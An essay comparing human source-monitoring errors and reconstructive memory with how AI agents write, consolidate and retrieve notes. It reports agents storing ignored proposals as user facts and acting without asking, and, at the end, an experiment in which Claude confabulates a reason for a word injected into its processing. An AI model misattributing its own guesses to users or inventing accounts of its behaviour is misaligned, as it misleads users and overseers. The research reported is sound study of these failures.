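# Human source-monitoring errors and the illusory truth effect as analogues for AI agent memory

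## Human memory and an agent's notes

Source-monitoring errors are mistakes about where information came from, such as taking a rumour for something one read, or something imagined for something seen. The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement truer if they have met it before. In the misinformation effect, misleading information that a person meets after an event makes their memory of the event less accurate. Something similar to these effects occurs in AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools, such as search or email, and can keep notes between sessions. An agent can write down a guess in one session and treat it as an established fact in a later one.

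That resemblance may be deep or superficial. Judging which requires some knowledge of how people remember and what an agent's memory consists of.

### How people rebuild an event

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the best-known case against the idea that memory is a recording. In experiments published in 1932, he gave students "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale whose plot was foreign to them, and asked them to retell it after various delays. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, they changed the order of events, supplied causes where the story gave none and left out what made no sense to them. Nobody fully replicated the result until Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*. They tested people after 15 minutes, after a week and, if they could still reach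 them, after six months. People forgot more as time went on, and distortions made up a growing share of what they still recalled.

Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, used the same folktale to study recall over the first twelve hours. They played it twice to 114 Harvard students, some in the morning and some in the evening, so that one group stayed awake until the test and the other slept. About half of each group also practised recalling the story by writing it down once, soon after hearing it. Typical errors included giving the warriors guns instead of bows and arrows and turning a seal hunt into a fishing trip. Some students wrote that one of the young men got into the canoe, which the plot implies but the story never states. Compared with students who neither slept nor practised, those who only slept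 accurately recalled 1.58 more of the story's 42 propositions and added 1.39 more inferences like the one about the canoe. Practice without sleep gave almost the same gains, 1.32 and 1.33. The scoring was strict and the totals were small, about three accurate propositions per person after sleep, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Still, accurate recall and plausible invention increased together, which would not happen if memory were a recording that only faded.

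None of this makes human memory generally unreliable. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) is a reminder that Bartlett himself reported several cases of impressively accurate recall.

Cheng (2024), in *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory*, proposes an account of how people store and recall events. During an event, attention selects part of what is happening, at some level of detail. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a trace of that selection, which amounts to the gist of the event. Later, a cue reactivates the trace, and general knowledge fills in what the trace lacks. If you remember a toaster in a friend's kitchen, you may have seen it there, or you may have seen it in the bathroom and misremembered the location because toasters are usually kept in kitchens.

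In *A Toaster in the Bathroom* (Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues, 2025), sixty young men walked through a virtual apartment that held 24 objects, half of them in a room where they did not belong. The men used 12 of the objects in small chores and only walked past the other 12. A day later, they placed all the objects on a plan of the apartment. When they misplaced an out-of-place object that they had only walked past, they put it in its usual room more often than in an unrelated one. They showed no such bias for objects they had used. This suggests that people use general knowledge to fill in weak memories, although the experimenters inferred from the task that these memories were weak and did not measure their strength directly.

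### Knowing a fact and remembering the occasion

Most people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but cannot say when they learned it. Psychologists call memory for particular experiences episodic memory, a term Endel Tulving coined, and memory for facts semantic memory. People often remember a fact but forget the occasion on which they learned it, which psychologists call source amnesia.

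Experimenters separate remembering from knowing by asking people what comes back to them. In *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, participants could answer "remember" only if they could have given some detail of the original encounter when asked. "Know" meant that a word felt familiar but brought no detail with it. The instructions called these answers "Type 1" and "Type 2", because the ordinary words are ambiguous, and told participants that they were not degrees of confidence. In everyday use, however, people do associate knowing with confidence. When *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* asked people what knowing means to them, the most frequent themes were familiarity, confidence and mastery. People who have forgotten where they came across a claim may therefore feel that they know it, rather than doubt it.

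Memories of specific episodes also come to resemble general knowledge over time. Researchers who hold a reconstructive view of memory call this "semantization", as in *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time*. In *Tracking the relation between gist and item memory*, people learned positions on a screen. Over one to two months, their memory for single positions faded faster than their memory for the centre of the group, and the positions they recalled drifted towards that centre.

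Researchers still disagree about whether episodic and semantic memory are separate systems. Both can hold the same content and they activate many of the same brain regions, and some researchers think that only the experience of recalling differs. Cheng argues that they are distinct because only episodic memory has a trace that refers to one particular event.

### The loop an agent's notes go through

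An agent starts each session with no memory of the last one. A language model processes a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Unless someone retrains the model between sessions, its only information about earlier sessions is the text that gets back into that window.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, writes the process as two equations. In words:

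- action = model (new input, notes retrieved for that input, current goals)
- new memory = update (old memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

As well as adding new entries, a memory update in a well-designed system summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. The update also uses the agent's own actions as input, so the agent's output affects what it reads later, and one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

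Suppose an agent handles orders for a small supplier. It looks up a client's last two deliveries, finds that both arrived on a Friday and that nobody complained, and writes, "the client probably prefers Friday delivery." The client has never expressed a preference. The context window still holds the two delivery records and the agent's reasoning, which are all a reader would need to judge the guess. Even so, the model can already misattribute the guess if it treats its own sentence as part of the client's file.

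If the agent then saves the sentence unchanged as a note, the note keeps the word "probably" but does not record where the claim came from. An agent reading the note in a later session cannot tell whether the claim was inferred or came from the client's assistant on the phone. A source label such as "inferred from two past deliveries, not confirmed" would make this clear.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They built matched conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement and the user either accepts or ignores it. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept some of the ignored proposals in memory. Depending on the agent and the model, they stored 86 to 100 per cent of those as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

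The next step is consolidation, in which a memory system extracts, shortens, merges or rewrites earlier text. In a harmless example from Du, a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the system turns the three events into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The general sentence is more useful than the three records, but it doesn't preserve them. The same operation could turn the delivery note into "Friday delivery, invoices by email" in a client profile, dropping "probably". If the agent made the same guess in three sessions, merging the notes may make it look like a preference backed by three observations, even though all three guesses rest on the same two deliveries. Du calls the slow loss of rare details over repeated summaries "summarization drift". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that repeated consolidation can even leave an agent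 worse off than one with no memory.

Weeks later the client places an order, and the system searches its notes. Retrieval usually returns only a few entries, so it may return the profile line without the delivery records. A source label can also be left out at this step if it is stored in a database field that retrieval does not copy into the context window.

Finally, the agent can make a mistake when it acts, even if the note it reads includes the hedge and the source. It might book Friday without asking, then write "booked Friday, as client prefers". At the next consolidation, two notes appear to support the preference, although the second is based only on the first.

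Chen and colleagues traced errors to these stages in four memory systems and found that the weak point differed between systems. LangMem lost the relevant information at writing in 46 per cent of its errors, and A-Mem failed to retrieve it in 55 per cent. In 47 per cent of MemOS's errors, the evidence was recoverable from the retrieved text but the agent still acted wrongly. Agents given the whole conversation history also made errors, 71 per cent of them with the evidence in the context window. These percentages are shares of errors, not failure rates. On matched pairs, where an agent had to act on the accepted proposal and ask first about the ignored one, no combination of model and memory system got more than 23 per cent right. The models were small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better at the action stage, but they cannot make up for a label that was never stored.

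### Weights and notes

The Friday preference was stored in a note, whereas a language model stores the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare these two kinds of storage in *Learning to Remember*. People can open a note, correct it, delete it and connect it to a source. A fact in the weights is hard to locate, correcting it may take special editing or retraining, and weights give the weakest support for checking what the system has stored. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It covers memory inside the model and leaves conversation records, user profiles and tool outputs to the wider study of agents.

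An agent's weights resemble human semantic memory fairly well, since a fact in the weights normally comes with no record of the occasion on which the model learned it. Notes are a poor match for episodic memory, because a note can record either an event ("on 3 March the client asked for Friday") or a bare fact ("client prefers Friday"), and both are lines of text in the same store. Notes also don't fade. Their text stays the same, however often it is read, until a program rewrites it. Han and colleagues attach a warning to each human concept they borrow. For consolidation, they warn that compression and deletion in an agent are policy choices, with no direct counterpart in biological consolidation or sleep.

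Still, the model interprets every note using its weights, which can add details that the note leaves out. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) models human memory in this way. Retrieval-augmented generation is a standard method in which a program finds stored text relevant to a question and gives it to a language model along with the question. In the simulation, the store represents the hippocampus and the language model represents the neocortex, which holds general knowledge. The store keeps a compressed code for the gist of each story, plus the phrases that the language model predicts least well. The language model recalls a story by rewriting it from those pieces. For one story, about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the store kept the gist and the detail that she napped on the way. The recalled version added a favourite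 exhibit, the shark tank.

Spens and Burgess also trained five copies of the model on Wikipedia articles, each on a different subject such as sport or politics, and then on "The War of the Ghosts". Each copy's retelling included words from its own subject. The simulation makes it plausible that storing a gist and regenerating the rest is enough to produce distortions like those Bartlett saw, but it does not establish that brains work this way. The usual agent also differs from the simulated model. It mostly keeps notes in ordinary words, and its weights stay fixed between sessions, so it has no equivalent of the simulation's retraining on its own memories.

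### When an analogy holds

Suppose a human clerk had made the same two observations about the client and, a month later, also mistook the Friday preference for something the client had said. The clerk would have made the same mistake as the agent. To find out whether the similarity goes further, we can check whether the agent shows the same pattern of errors as people, whether those errors have the same cause, and whether the same remedy works.

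An agent that shares a human error pattern should make the error more or less often under the same conditions as people do. In the virtual apartment, people favoured the usual room only for objects they had not used. An agent that assigned every toaster to the kitchen, whether or not it had used the toaster, would make the same error but would not match the human pattern.

Causes are easier to establish for agents than for people, because an engineer can compare a note before and after consolidation, put the word "probably" back and run the agent again. But whether a clerk's error and an agent's have the same cause depends on how finely the cause is described. Cheng, writing about memory systems, points out that any claim that two things are distinct depends on how much they may differ and still count as the same, and that researchers rarely state that threshold. The clerk and the agent may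 both use general knowledge to fill gaps in a stored gist, but only the clerk's error can come from a weak hippocampal trace. The most useful level of description is probably the one at which a remedy would act.

Comparing remedies is therefore an imperfect way to test whether the clerk and the agent went wrong for the same reason, because writing down the source at the time would help both even if the reasons differed. Asking for more thought is a sharper test. A clerk who stops to think may recover the occasion, since people can often remember more than first comes to mind, but an agent whose notes have lost the source has nothing to recover. When Chen and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-Flash only the content of the assistant's proposals, switching on its step-by-step reasoning raised its score on the matched pairs from 4 to 7 per cent. When they also supplied whether the user had accepted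 each proposal, it scored 43 per cent without reasoning and 73 per cent with it. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed near zero even with that label, so the label helps only if the model acts on it.

If all three answers are yes, the human finding carries over to agents, and the methods psychologists have developed for dealing with it probably do too. If the pattern matches but the cause does not, the human research can still help predict when an agent will go wrong, but it is a poor guide to fixing the error. If the pattern does not match, the human error does not carry over, even if one person's mistake looks much like one agent's.

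## How people judge where a memory came from

A month after noticing two Friday deliveries, a clerk remembers that the client prefers Fridays. The clerk may also recall the client's voice on the telephone, the effort of comparing dates in a file, or nothing else. The memory has no label such as "the client said so" or "I worked this out", so the clerk has to infer its source from whatever comes to mind.

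People infer where a memory came from, a process psychologists call source monitoring. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed a framework that covers errors as different as mistaken eyewitness testimony, unintended plagiarism and taking fiction for fact. Researchers still use this framework as their starting point.

### The evidence people go on

People store some features of an event, such as the place, the colours, who was there and their own thoughts, and later recall a few or many of them. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, describe how people use these features to infer a memory's source. Sights and sounds suggest that the event really happened. Traces of mental effort, such as deliberately forming an image, suggest that the person imagined it. A time and place tie the memory to one occasion, and a memory without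 such details may pass for general knowledge, a belief or an inference. People also consider plausibility, for instance when deciding whether they read about an alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine.

These clues separate sources only on average, because the features of memories from different sources overlap. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Johnson and Mitchell therefore hold that correct and incorrect source judgements come from the same process, so a mistake need not mean that anything has malfunctioned.

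Most source judgements are quick and involve no deliberate thought, but people check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may recall that Frank was out of town that week and conclude that the memory must be wrong. Psychologists call this disqualifying monitoring, because one memory rules out another. People differ in how well they do it, and *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition* (Ball, Robison and colleagues, 2021) traces some false recognition to those differences.

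Quick judgements are risky partly because it takes less information to recognise something than to say where it came from. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) reviews experiments in which people had to answer at a signal, sometimes very soon after seeing an item. They could tell that an item was old before they could tell its source. It is less clear whether people start searching for the source before they have finished recognising the item. Tanyas and colleagues asked about the source either straight after each word or in a separate block of questions, and found no sign of such an early start.

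### Thoughts mistaken for perceptions

The framework covers three kinds of judgement. External source monitoring means deciding which outside source a memory came from, such as which of two colleagues mentioned a delay. A witness who mistakes a detail from a leading question for something they saw at the scene has made an external error. Internal source monitoring means distinguishing between one's own thoughts and actions, such as whether one said something aloud or only thought it. Reality monitoring means distinguishing what one produced from what came from outside. A clerk who mistakes their own inference for a client's request has made a reality-monitoring error.

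Experiments had produced reality-monitoring errors before Johnson and Raye introduced the idea in 1981. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of the word while listening. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remember hearing that he broke it. In both cases, people add something to make sense of what they hear, then remember it as something they heard. Similar confusions may help explain why people come to believe answers they invented under pressure.

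Brain imaging suggests that reality monitoring differs somewhat from other source judgements. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, Turner, Simons and colleagues (2008) asked people whether they had perceived or imagined an item, or which of two lists it had appeared in. The outer parts of the very front of the brain were active in both tasks, while the parts nearer the midline had a different role.

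### Familiar names that seem famous

Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, designed an experiment in which forgetting where a name came from leads to a visible mistake. Forty students read aloud 40 names of people who were not famous, such as "Sebastian Weisdorf". Each name stayed on the screen for two seconds. Half the students gave the names their full attention. The rest also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row.

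The experimenters then told everyone that none of the names they had read was famous, and asked them to judge which names on a longer list were famous. The list mixed 30 of the old names with 30 new nonfamous names and 60 names of moderately famous people, such as Christopher Wren. Anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" could rule him out, but someone who found the name familiar without knowing why might mistake that familiarity for fame.

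In a further experiment, 32 students read the names with full attention, and half of them then did the digit task while judging fame. The table gives the percentage of names that students called famous in each experiment.

| Attention | Not famous, read earlier | Not famous, new | Famous, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | 31 | 62 |
| Divided while reading | 27 | 17 | 49 |
| Full (further experiment) | 13 | 18 | 54 |
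| Divided while judging | 28 | 14 | 49 |

Students who had read a non-famous name earlier were less likely to call it famous if they had read it with full attention, but more likely to if they had been distracted. A separate memory test showed that this was because distracted students were worse at recognising the names they had read. Students who had read with full attention picked out 63 per cent of those names and wrongly picked none of the new ones, whereas those distracted while reading picked out 30 per cent and wrongly picked 11 per cent of the new ones.

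However, distraction did not make the names less familiar. In another experiment, with 64 students, half of the names on the first list were famous, so remembering that a name had been on it did not help students judge whether it was famous. Reading a name beforehand raised the share of "famous" answers from 32 to 46 per cent, and the increase was about the same with and without distraction.

The results for students distracted only while judging are more surprising, since these students had read the names with full attention and had presumably stored the source. They made the mistake because they did not try to recall it. Jacoby and colleagues excluded 11 students who did poorly on the digit task. Those students' answers resembled those given with full attention, perhaps because they could not stop checking their memories. Jacoby tried the task too and found it impossible because he could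 not stop checking either. The result therefore describes people who can stop checking when they are distracted, and may overstate the effect for everyone else.

Jacoby and colleagues also cite a companion study in which people avoided some of these mistakes when the experimenters asked them directly whether they had read each name before. So people often have the source in memory but don't check it.

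When people cannot explain why a name is familiar, their expectations affect how they interpret that familiarity. Banaji adapted the task to study gender stereotypes. Participants pronounced 72 names of famous and unknown men and women, then judged fame one or two days later. They needed less evidence to call a familiar man famous than a familiar woman.

### Borrowed ideas

People sometimes mistake someone else's idea for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. In the standard experiment, published by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy in 1989, groups of four students took turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and afterward to produce examples that nobody in the group had given.

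The Marginalian (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's summary of the results. When recalling their own examples, 75 per cent of students included at least one that belonged to someone else, and 70 per cent repeated at least one old example when trying to produce new ones. Nearly all the repeated items came from other students. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that students claimed others' ideas in 3 to 9 per cent of cases. Even when the error rate per answer is low, most people can make at least one mistake. If someone gives 16 answers, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of being someone else's, the chance of at least one such error is about 69 per cent.

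These figures may overstate inadvertent plagiarism for two reasons. Brown and Murphy required students to recall as many examples as they had originally given, so some students may have filled the last lines with words they suspected were not theirs. Common words may also come to mind again because they are common. In *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998), people repeated real category members more often than chance would predict, but they did not repeat made-up ones. However, *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism than in the category task when people took turns with a computer partner to find words in puzzles.

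Brown and Murphy's task also misses cases where people credit their own ideas to their partners, because it never asks them to recall what their partners said. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, added that question and let people leave answers blank. In their first experiment, 40 students worked in pairs and took turns to think of words beginning with letters such as "BE". When they recalled the words a few minutes later, they listed more of their own words as their partner's than their partner's words as their own. In a version with categories such as fruit and furniture, people made twice as many source errors when listing their partner's answers as when listing their own.

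People remember their own ideas better than their partner's, so they have more of their own to credit to the partner by mistake, and doing so doesn't show that they are simply generous. When Hollins and colleagues compared the share of recalled ideas that people put under the wrong name, they found no reliable difference between people's own ideas and their partner's.

People who recognise an idea but cannot remember where it came from tend to credit it to someone else, which researchers call the "it had to be you" effect. In larger groups this is a sensible guess, because most of the ideas came from other people. In experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, people claimed more of the others' ideas as their own when they had produced a larger share of the ideas.

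People are more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked students in groups of four to think of new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Right afterwards, each student wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas, imagined others and left the rest alone. A week later, the 27 students who returned tried to recall only their own ideas. They wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas from the set they had left alone and 0.50 from the set they had imagined, a difference too small to be reliable. They claimed about 1.4 from each of the two sets they had improved, one for their own use and one for an older adult's. In a second experiment, with ideas about student life, the averages were 0.62 for ideas left alone, 0.66 for imagined ideas and 1.59 for improved ideas.

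Perfect and Stark explain the result with the source-monitoring framework, in which memories carry traces of the mental effort that produced them. Improving an idea requires a person to generate something, and the memory of doing so resembles the memory of having the original idea. Imagining an idea leaves mostly visual traces, which are easier to tell apart from those of inventing it. Personal relevance does not explain the effect, since it made no difference whose use the students had in mind. In earlier experiments, people kept claiming improved ideas as their own even when they could earn money by avoiding it.

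The 2013 review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation of unintended plagiarism. Some repeated words in the category task are probably coincidences, so source monitoring does not have to explain all of them.

### Keeping the fact and losing the source

Source amnesia is common in healthy people, but it can be much more severe after brain damage. People with frontal lobe damage may recall newly taught facts about as well as anyone else, yet say they read them somewhere or saw them on television, when they learned them minutes earlier in the experiment. Some amnesic patients seem to judge by familiarity alone. Jacoby and colleagues cite a study by Huppert and Piercy in which patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, tended to mistake items they had seen often for items they had seen recently, and vice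 versa. People with normal memories could tell the two apart by recalling particular occasions.

Ageing has a similar but milder effect. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) raised the possibility that it damages memory for sources in particular. According to *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*, older adults lose more memory for sources than for the items themselves. Their source errors often accompany poor scores on tests that rely on the frontal lobes.

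Delay makes source errors more common in people of any age. Hollins and colleagues asked 19 people to list their own and their partner's answers side by side. Participants put 6.3 per cent of their own ideas under the wrong name after one day and 17.2 per cent after a week. For their partner's ideas, the figure rose from 9.4 to 22.1 per cent. In a further experiment, people wrote down everything that came to mind and marked which answers belonged on the list. Wrong ideas came to mind no more readily after a week, but people were worse at rejecting them, and this accounted for the entire effect of delay.

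Forgetting the source can matter a good deal for rumours. Jacoby and colleagues compare their results with early research on persuasion, in which a message from an unreliable source had little influence at first but changed people's attitudes after a delay. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and his co-workers suggested that people discounted the message while they remembered who sent it, and stopped once they forgot.

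Distraction during learning also harms memory for a source more than it harms recognition of the item, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes. A distracted person may take in a claim well enough to recognise it later but fail to connect it with the speaker or the setting. The false-fame experiments showed that distraction during judgement can lead to the same mistake even when the person stored the connection.

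Similar sources are easier to confuse because the remembered features fit both. Hollins and colleagues describe an experiment by Hunt and Smith in which people studied two lists of words and later had to recognise words from only one. Some people did the same task with both lists, such as rating how pleasant each word was, and others did a different task with each. Under time pressure, people who had done the same task could no longer tell the lists apart, but the others still could. Distinctive sources therefore need less checking, which helps most when people are in a hurry.

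### Separating memory from guessing

People can name a source correctly without remembering it. Someone who says "that was my idea" may remember having it, or may have no memory of its origin and say "mine" out of habit. *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) presents a family of models for separating these possibilities. A multinomial model predicts the share of answers in each of several categories, in this case "self", "other" and "new".

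For an item that the person generated, the model runs as follows:

- With probability D, the person detects that the item is old.
- After detecting it, the person remembers its source with probability d and answers "self".
- If the person detects the item but does not remember its source, they guess "self" with probability a.
- If the person does not detect the item, they guess that it is old with probability b, and after that guess "self" with probability g.

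Adding up the routes that end in "self" gives:

P("self") = D·d + D(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·b·g

Suppose D = 0.8, d = 0.5, a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and g = 0.3. The person detects the item and remembers its source with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Detecting the item but only guessing its source correctly adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. Failing to detect it, but correctly guessing both that it is old and what its source was, adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012. The total probability of naming the correct source is 0.532.

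If d falls to 0, so that the person never remembers a source, and everything else stays the same, the probability of answering "self" falls to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.012 = 0.252.

| Answer to a self-generated item | d = 0.5 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Self" | 0.532 | 0.252 |
| "Other" | 0.308 | 0.588 |
| "New" | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The person still calls the item old 84 per cent of the time, so a test of recognition alone would show no change. But after detecting the item, the person can only guess its source out of habit. If the item is the clerk's own inference and "other" means the client, the clerk's chance of crediting it to the client rises from 31 to 59 per cent.

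A different guessing habit could hide the loss. If d is 0 and a is 0.8, the person answers "self" to 65 per cent of their own items, which looks better than the 53 per cent of someone who remembers half of the sources. But they would also answer "self" to 65 per cent of someone else's items, if they detected those equally well, so counting correct answers for only one source can be misleading.

Researchers cannot observe D or d, so they estimate them from answers to several kinds of item. In this version of the model, people can only guess about new items, so the share of new items they call old gives b, and the share of those they credit to themselves gives g. The share of old items that people call new then gives D. In the example, people call 16 per cent of old items new, which equals (1 − D) × 0.8, so D is 0.8.

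The remaining data are not enough to determine a and a separate d for each source, so researchers have to add an assumption. One option is to assume that D and d are the same for both sources. The person answers "self" to 53.2 per cent of their own items and 13.2 per cent of the other person's. Guessing adds equally to both figures, so the difference, 0.4, must be D·d, and dividing by D, which is 0.8, gives d = 0.5. Another option is to assume that people guess a source in the same way whether or not they detected the item. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* uses a single guessing rate of this kind to measure whether people remember which faces belonged to cheaters.

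The psychologist Ronald Kinchla objected to the model's thresholds, meaning its assumption that a person either remembers a source or has to guess. Signal-detection theory, the main alternative, treats memory as evidence that varies in strength. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) replied in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* that their model was a good approximation. They also questioned whether the standard graphs for testing thresholds are valid for source judgements, which are more complicated than yes-or-no recognition.

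Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder later published a version of the model in which people can also detect that an item is new. *Adaptive memory* calls it one of the most widely used and best validated models of its type. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared it with a signal-detection model in five experiments and found the two at least equally valid for measurement. The estimates are therefore useful even if source memory comes in degrees, but a d of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that people remember half of the sources perfectly and the rest not at all.

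People seldom guess at random about where a memory came from. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* measures source memory and guessing separately because expectations affect them differently. The men in the virtual apartment who put objects in their usual rooms may have been guessing from what they knew about homes. A clerk whose clients normally state their own preferences has a similar reason to attribute the Friday preference to the client. That guess would usually be right, but this client never expressed a preference.

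## Whether a language model can tell its own words from what it was told

A clerk can rely only on memory to decide whether the client asked for Friday deliveries. A language model in the middle of a conversation has a more reliable record, because its context window holds the transcript, with markers that show which turns came from the user and which from the model. If it checks the transcript, it should never mistake its own words for the user's.

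### Copied words and invented words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human experiment to test how well models can tell their own words from words they were given. They gave a model pairs of related words. In half of the pairs, both words were present and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the second word was blank and the model had to come up with one, for example "needle" to go with "thread". The model also rated how closely the words were related, answered whether the second word was "external" (given) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

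The model writes out the second word in both cases, so it cannot tell from its own turns whether it produced the word or was given it. It has to check whether the user's turn contained the word or a blank.

Ranjan and colleagues tested six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. They arranged the conversation in three ways. The model did all four tasks in a single answer, did them in four successive turns, or worked through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources.

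When the question came straight after the word, all six models correctly identified every word they had generated. A model that always answered "internal" would get the same score, and most of the models leaned towards that answer, so the results for words supplied by the user are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94 per cent of the supplied words when it did everything in one answer and all of them when it worked in four turns. Gemma 3 12B, the smallest model, identified only 48 per cent in four turns, so it labelled about half of the user's words as its own.

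Some mistakes began when a model misread the supplied word and wrote a different one. In the single-answer arrangement, Gemma 3 12B did this in 63 per cent of 144 pairs. These errors need separate treatment because "internal" is arguably the right answer if a model has replaced the user's word with its own. Gemma always named the right source for the 53 words it copied correctly. Spreading the tasks over four turns cut its copying errors to 10 per cent, but it then named the right source for only 54 per cent of the words it had copied correctly.

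### After a block of other words

In the delayed test, each conversation contained 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with a supplied word. The models identified the source of 76 per cent of the supplied words correctly, but only 38 per cent of their own, down from a perfect score and worse than guessing. They now leaned towards answering "external".

In other runs, each new message included feedback on whether the model's previous answer had been correct. With this feedback, accuracy was about 57 per cent for both kinds of word. The models seem to have learned to recognise their own words, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The table gives the percentage of words that the models called their own.

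| | Self-generated words | Supplied words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5 | 23.7 | 14.8 |
| With feedback | 56.7 | 43.5 | 13.2 |

Feedback made the language models more likely to answer "internal" whatever the source. Batchelder and Riefer's model of source monitoring leads to the same conclusion if we assume that the language models detect every word as old and remember both sources equally well. The probability of remembering a source, d, is then the difference between the two columns, 0.15 without feedback and 0.13 with it. The probability of guessing "internal" when the source is not remembered rises from 0.28 to 0.50.

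These averages combine very different models. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal-detection theory that is zero when a judge cannot tell two sources apart, even if the judge favours one answer. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to zero. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones. A judge who favours neither answer scores 2.0 by being right about 84 per cent of the time.

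In the shorter conversations, feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's score to 2.3 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95, which means that Gemma labeled its own words "external" more often than it did the supplied ones. Gemma could still distinguish the two kinds of word to some extent, but with the labels swapped.

Feedback also multiplied the odds of misreading a supplied word by 3.7. But copying errors do not explain the poor results after a delay. Without feedback, models named the right source for only 79 per cent of the supplied words they had copied correctly, whereas most models scored nearly perfectly on such words in the immediate test.

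After a delay, the models' average confidence was practically the same for right and wrong answers, differing by a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale. Confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers. Even when Llama 3.3 70B was at its most accurate, it was often more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about a third of the time, partly because the model was more confident about one kind of source than the other.

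### The comparison with people

Ranjan and colleagues took their word pairs from an earlier human study, and the models' errors resemble the human ones in two ways. People also tended to mistake words they had imagined for words they had seen, and when they judged imagined words, they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The models resemble people less when the words are closely related. A closely related word comes to people's minds easily and leaves little trace of mental effort, so they are more likely to think that somebody else supplied it. In the models, relatedness had almost no effect on source judgements, and in the immediate tests it made copying slightly more accurate. This suggests that the models' bias, though similar to the human one, has a different cause.

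Related words can still make a model wrongly recognise a word it has not seen. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 lists of words related to a word left off the list, such as "needle". GPT-4 recognised every word from the lists, but it also wrongly recognised 11 per cent of the missing words, compared with 5 per cent of other words it had not seen. The study used only 12 lists, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

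The cause also differs, because a person in the human version has to recall how a word arose, while the model's transcript contained the answer. The models were more like the distracted students in the false-fame experiments, who had probably stored the source of a name but did not check it. Another possible explanation is that the experimenters left the maximum length of the context window at their software's default, so the longest conversations may have lost their earliest turns. Llama 3.3 70B's good scores suggest that this was not the main problem.

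These percentages are a poor guide to the error rates of current agents, because the models were small by today's standards and single words carry much less information about their origin than an email or a search result. The experiment does show that a model can answer perfectly when asked immediately and badly when asked a few turns later, without sounding less sure.

### Words put into a model's mouth

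People also judge a memory's source by traces of their own thinking. A language model may have a rough equivalent in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Later steps in the same conversation can draw on these activations, so the model could check what it had been about to say as well as what the transcript contains.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to answer with the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange while adding the activation pattern for "bread" to Claude's processing of the original sentence. Claude became more likely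 to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the replaced answer did not have a similar effect.

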